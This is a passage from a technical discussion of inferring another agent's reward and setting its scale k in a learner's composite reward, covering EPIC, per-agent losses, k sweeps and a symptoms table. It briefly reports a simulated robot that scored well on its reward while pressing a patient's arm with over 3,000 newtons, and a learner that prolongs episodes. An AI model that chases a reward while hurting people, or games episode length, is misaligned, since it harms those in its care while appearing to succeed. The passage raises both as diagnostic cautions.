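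Grids cause a further problem because agents can move only to neighbouring cells. A 10 × 10 grid has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, but an agent moving one step at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) tested EPIC on two versions of the same reward that differed only by shaping. When movement was limited to neighbouring cells, EPIC did hardly better than a plain correlation with no adjustment. The door example suggests why. The door never closes again, so a record of real games has no reward for that move. Without it, the average from an open door is −1 instead of −5.5, and after the adjustment, opening the door still looks about 4 points better than leaving it shut. Nyanhongo and colleagues propose a more robust measure that adds averaging terms and, like EPIC, ignores scale.

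Researchers still use EPIC for learned rewards, as in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). But *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares methods that use language models to write rewards for simulated robots, reports almost no correlation (−0.08 and +0.08 on two sets of tasks) between a reward's EPIC distance from the reference reward and its benchmark score. Gleave and colleagues had found that low distances predicted good training results. The findings may differ partly because the newer study took its moves only from a competent policy. Its rewards were also all much closer to the reference than random ones, which left a narrower range of distances in which to detect a correlation.

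### Loss to each agent

The next check is to let the learner act on the composite reward and record each agent's results separately. The learner's loss is a selfish learner's return minus its own. The other agent's result should be measured by its true reward if the experimenter knows it, and otherwise by counting events such as pellets eaten, harm suffered or moves spent behind the door. Scoring it by the inferred reward would be circular, and adding the two agents' results would require the scale that is being tested.

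Comparing what the learner gives up with what the other agent gains helps to tell a wrong reward from a wrong k. If the learner gives up nothing and the other agent stays stuck, k may be too small. If the learner gives up 10 points and the other agent still gains nothing, the inferred reward is probably wrong, as happened with the partners built from poor altruism estimates.

Someone should also watch some of the games. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a simulated robot that scored well on the reference reward for scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain.

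### Sweeping k

The last check is to retrain the learner with k at several powers of ten, keeping w and everything else the same. Suppose the estimate gives an open door a value of 10 to the yellow agent and gives −2 to the learner eating one of its own pellets, which is worth 10 to the learner. With w = 0.5, the composite rewards are:

| k | Opening the door | Eating one of its own pellets |
|---|---|---|
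| 0.01 | −0.45 | 4.99 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 4.9 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 4 |
| 10 | 49.5 | −5 |
| 100 | 499.5 | −95 |

The learner starts helping when k passes 0.1 and stops doing its own task when k passes 5. Between those values, the exact k hardly matters, so there is no need to decide between two reasonable rules that set k to 1 and 3. But if the rules give 1 and 20, the choice between them determines whether the learner keeps doing its own task, and it has to be justified.

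If no value of k makes the learner both help and finish its task, the ratios between the inferred weights are probably wrong. Behaviour can also change abruptly, as it did for Noothigattu and colleagues' Pac-Man, so a finer sweep around each change is worthwhile. If the learner's weight w varies from move to move, the sweep should also rescale the values that determine w.

### Common symptoms

Large step penalties come up repeatedly with the cascaded method. When Senadeera and colleagues tested EMOTE against it, they found such penalties in the game with three agents collecting pellets and in an adversarial game. Like most of the symptoms below, a large step penalty has more than one possible cause.

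| Symptom | Likely causes | Check that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Large step penalty | Arbitrary offsets in the classifier's scores, or an agent that really is in a hurry | Refit with a different training time. If the penalty survives, let the agent end the game early by giving up a pellet, and see whether it does |
| A weight changes sign between layouts | Leftover shaping, a different definition of the event, or too little data | Define the event identically in both layouts, then use each estimate to predict moves in the other. If both predict well, suspect shaping |
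| The learner never helps | k is too small, the estimate gives help no value, or the learner hasn't discovered how to help | Raise k to 1,000. If nothing changes, switch to the hand-coded reward. If it still doesn't help, the problem is in training |
| The learner neglects its own task | k is too large, or the estimate penalises the learner's own successes too heavily | Lower k. If the learner stops helping before it returns to its task, the ratios between weights are wrong |
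| The learner prolongs episodes | A positive constant on every move, or shaping that no longer cancels because w varies | Hold w fixed. If the learner still delays, subtract a constant from the inferred reward for every move |

### Evidence about stakes from outside ordinary behaviour

These checks can show whether k matters, but not whether it is right. Better evidence would have to connect the other agent's rewards to the learner's in a way that ordinary play doesn't. Nobody seems to have tried this yet in a shared game like the door game, but such evidence could come from at least three sources.

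**Trades against a shared resource.** Suppose both agents are battery-powered robots. The learner will give up to 2 units of charge for a red pellet worth 10 points, so a unit is worth 5 points to it. The yellow agent will give up to 4 units for a yellow pellet. If charge is worth as much to the yellow agent as to the learner, the yellow pellet is worth 20 of the learner's points, and if its inferred reward is 2, k should be 10. But if the yellow agent has a full battery and values charge half as much, k should be 5. The method assumes that the resource matters equally to both agents, which is reasonable for two identical robots with equal charge but not for a rich person and a poor one trading in money.

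**Error rates that vary with the stakes.** One test is to put two yellow pellets where there was one, so that twice as much depends on the same choice. The softmax model predicts that the log odds of the better action will double, for example from 1.1 (odds of 3:1) to 2.2 (odds of 9:1). An ε-greedy agent's error rate wouldn't change, so the learner would know not to infer the stakes from its mistakes. Even if the softmax model passes, the inferred size of the stakes still depends on β. An and Du's proof that behaviour identifies differences in payoff also assumes that agents respond to stakes in this way, and their method takes β as an input. Villin and Dimitrakakis treat β as unknown in their experiments and put a prior on it, but the prior then helps determine the scale. To set the scale from error rates, the learner has to assume that the other agent is about as careful as some agent whose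 stakes it already knows.

**Reports by the agent.** A person can say how much something matters to them. Relying on these reports assumes that people use the scale in the same way, so that one person's 8 out of 10 means as much as another's. It also assumes that they report honestly, which they may have good reason not to do. Suppose the learner would lose 8 points by opening the door, the yellow agent would gain 5, and the learner weights both equally. The learner will keep the door shut if the yellow agent honestly reports 5, but open it if the agent reports 9. If exaggerating has no downside, the yellow agent should always claim a large number.

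One way to discourage this is to require the agent, in return for help, to hand over enough charge to make up for the learner's 8 points. An agent that gains only 5 would then do better to tell the truth. But the amount of charge handed over measures the stakes only if charge is worth the same to both agents, and an agent with an empty battery couldn't ask for help at all.
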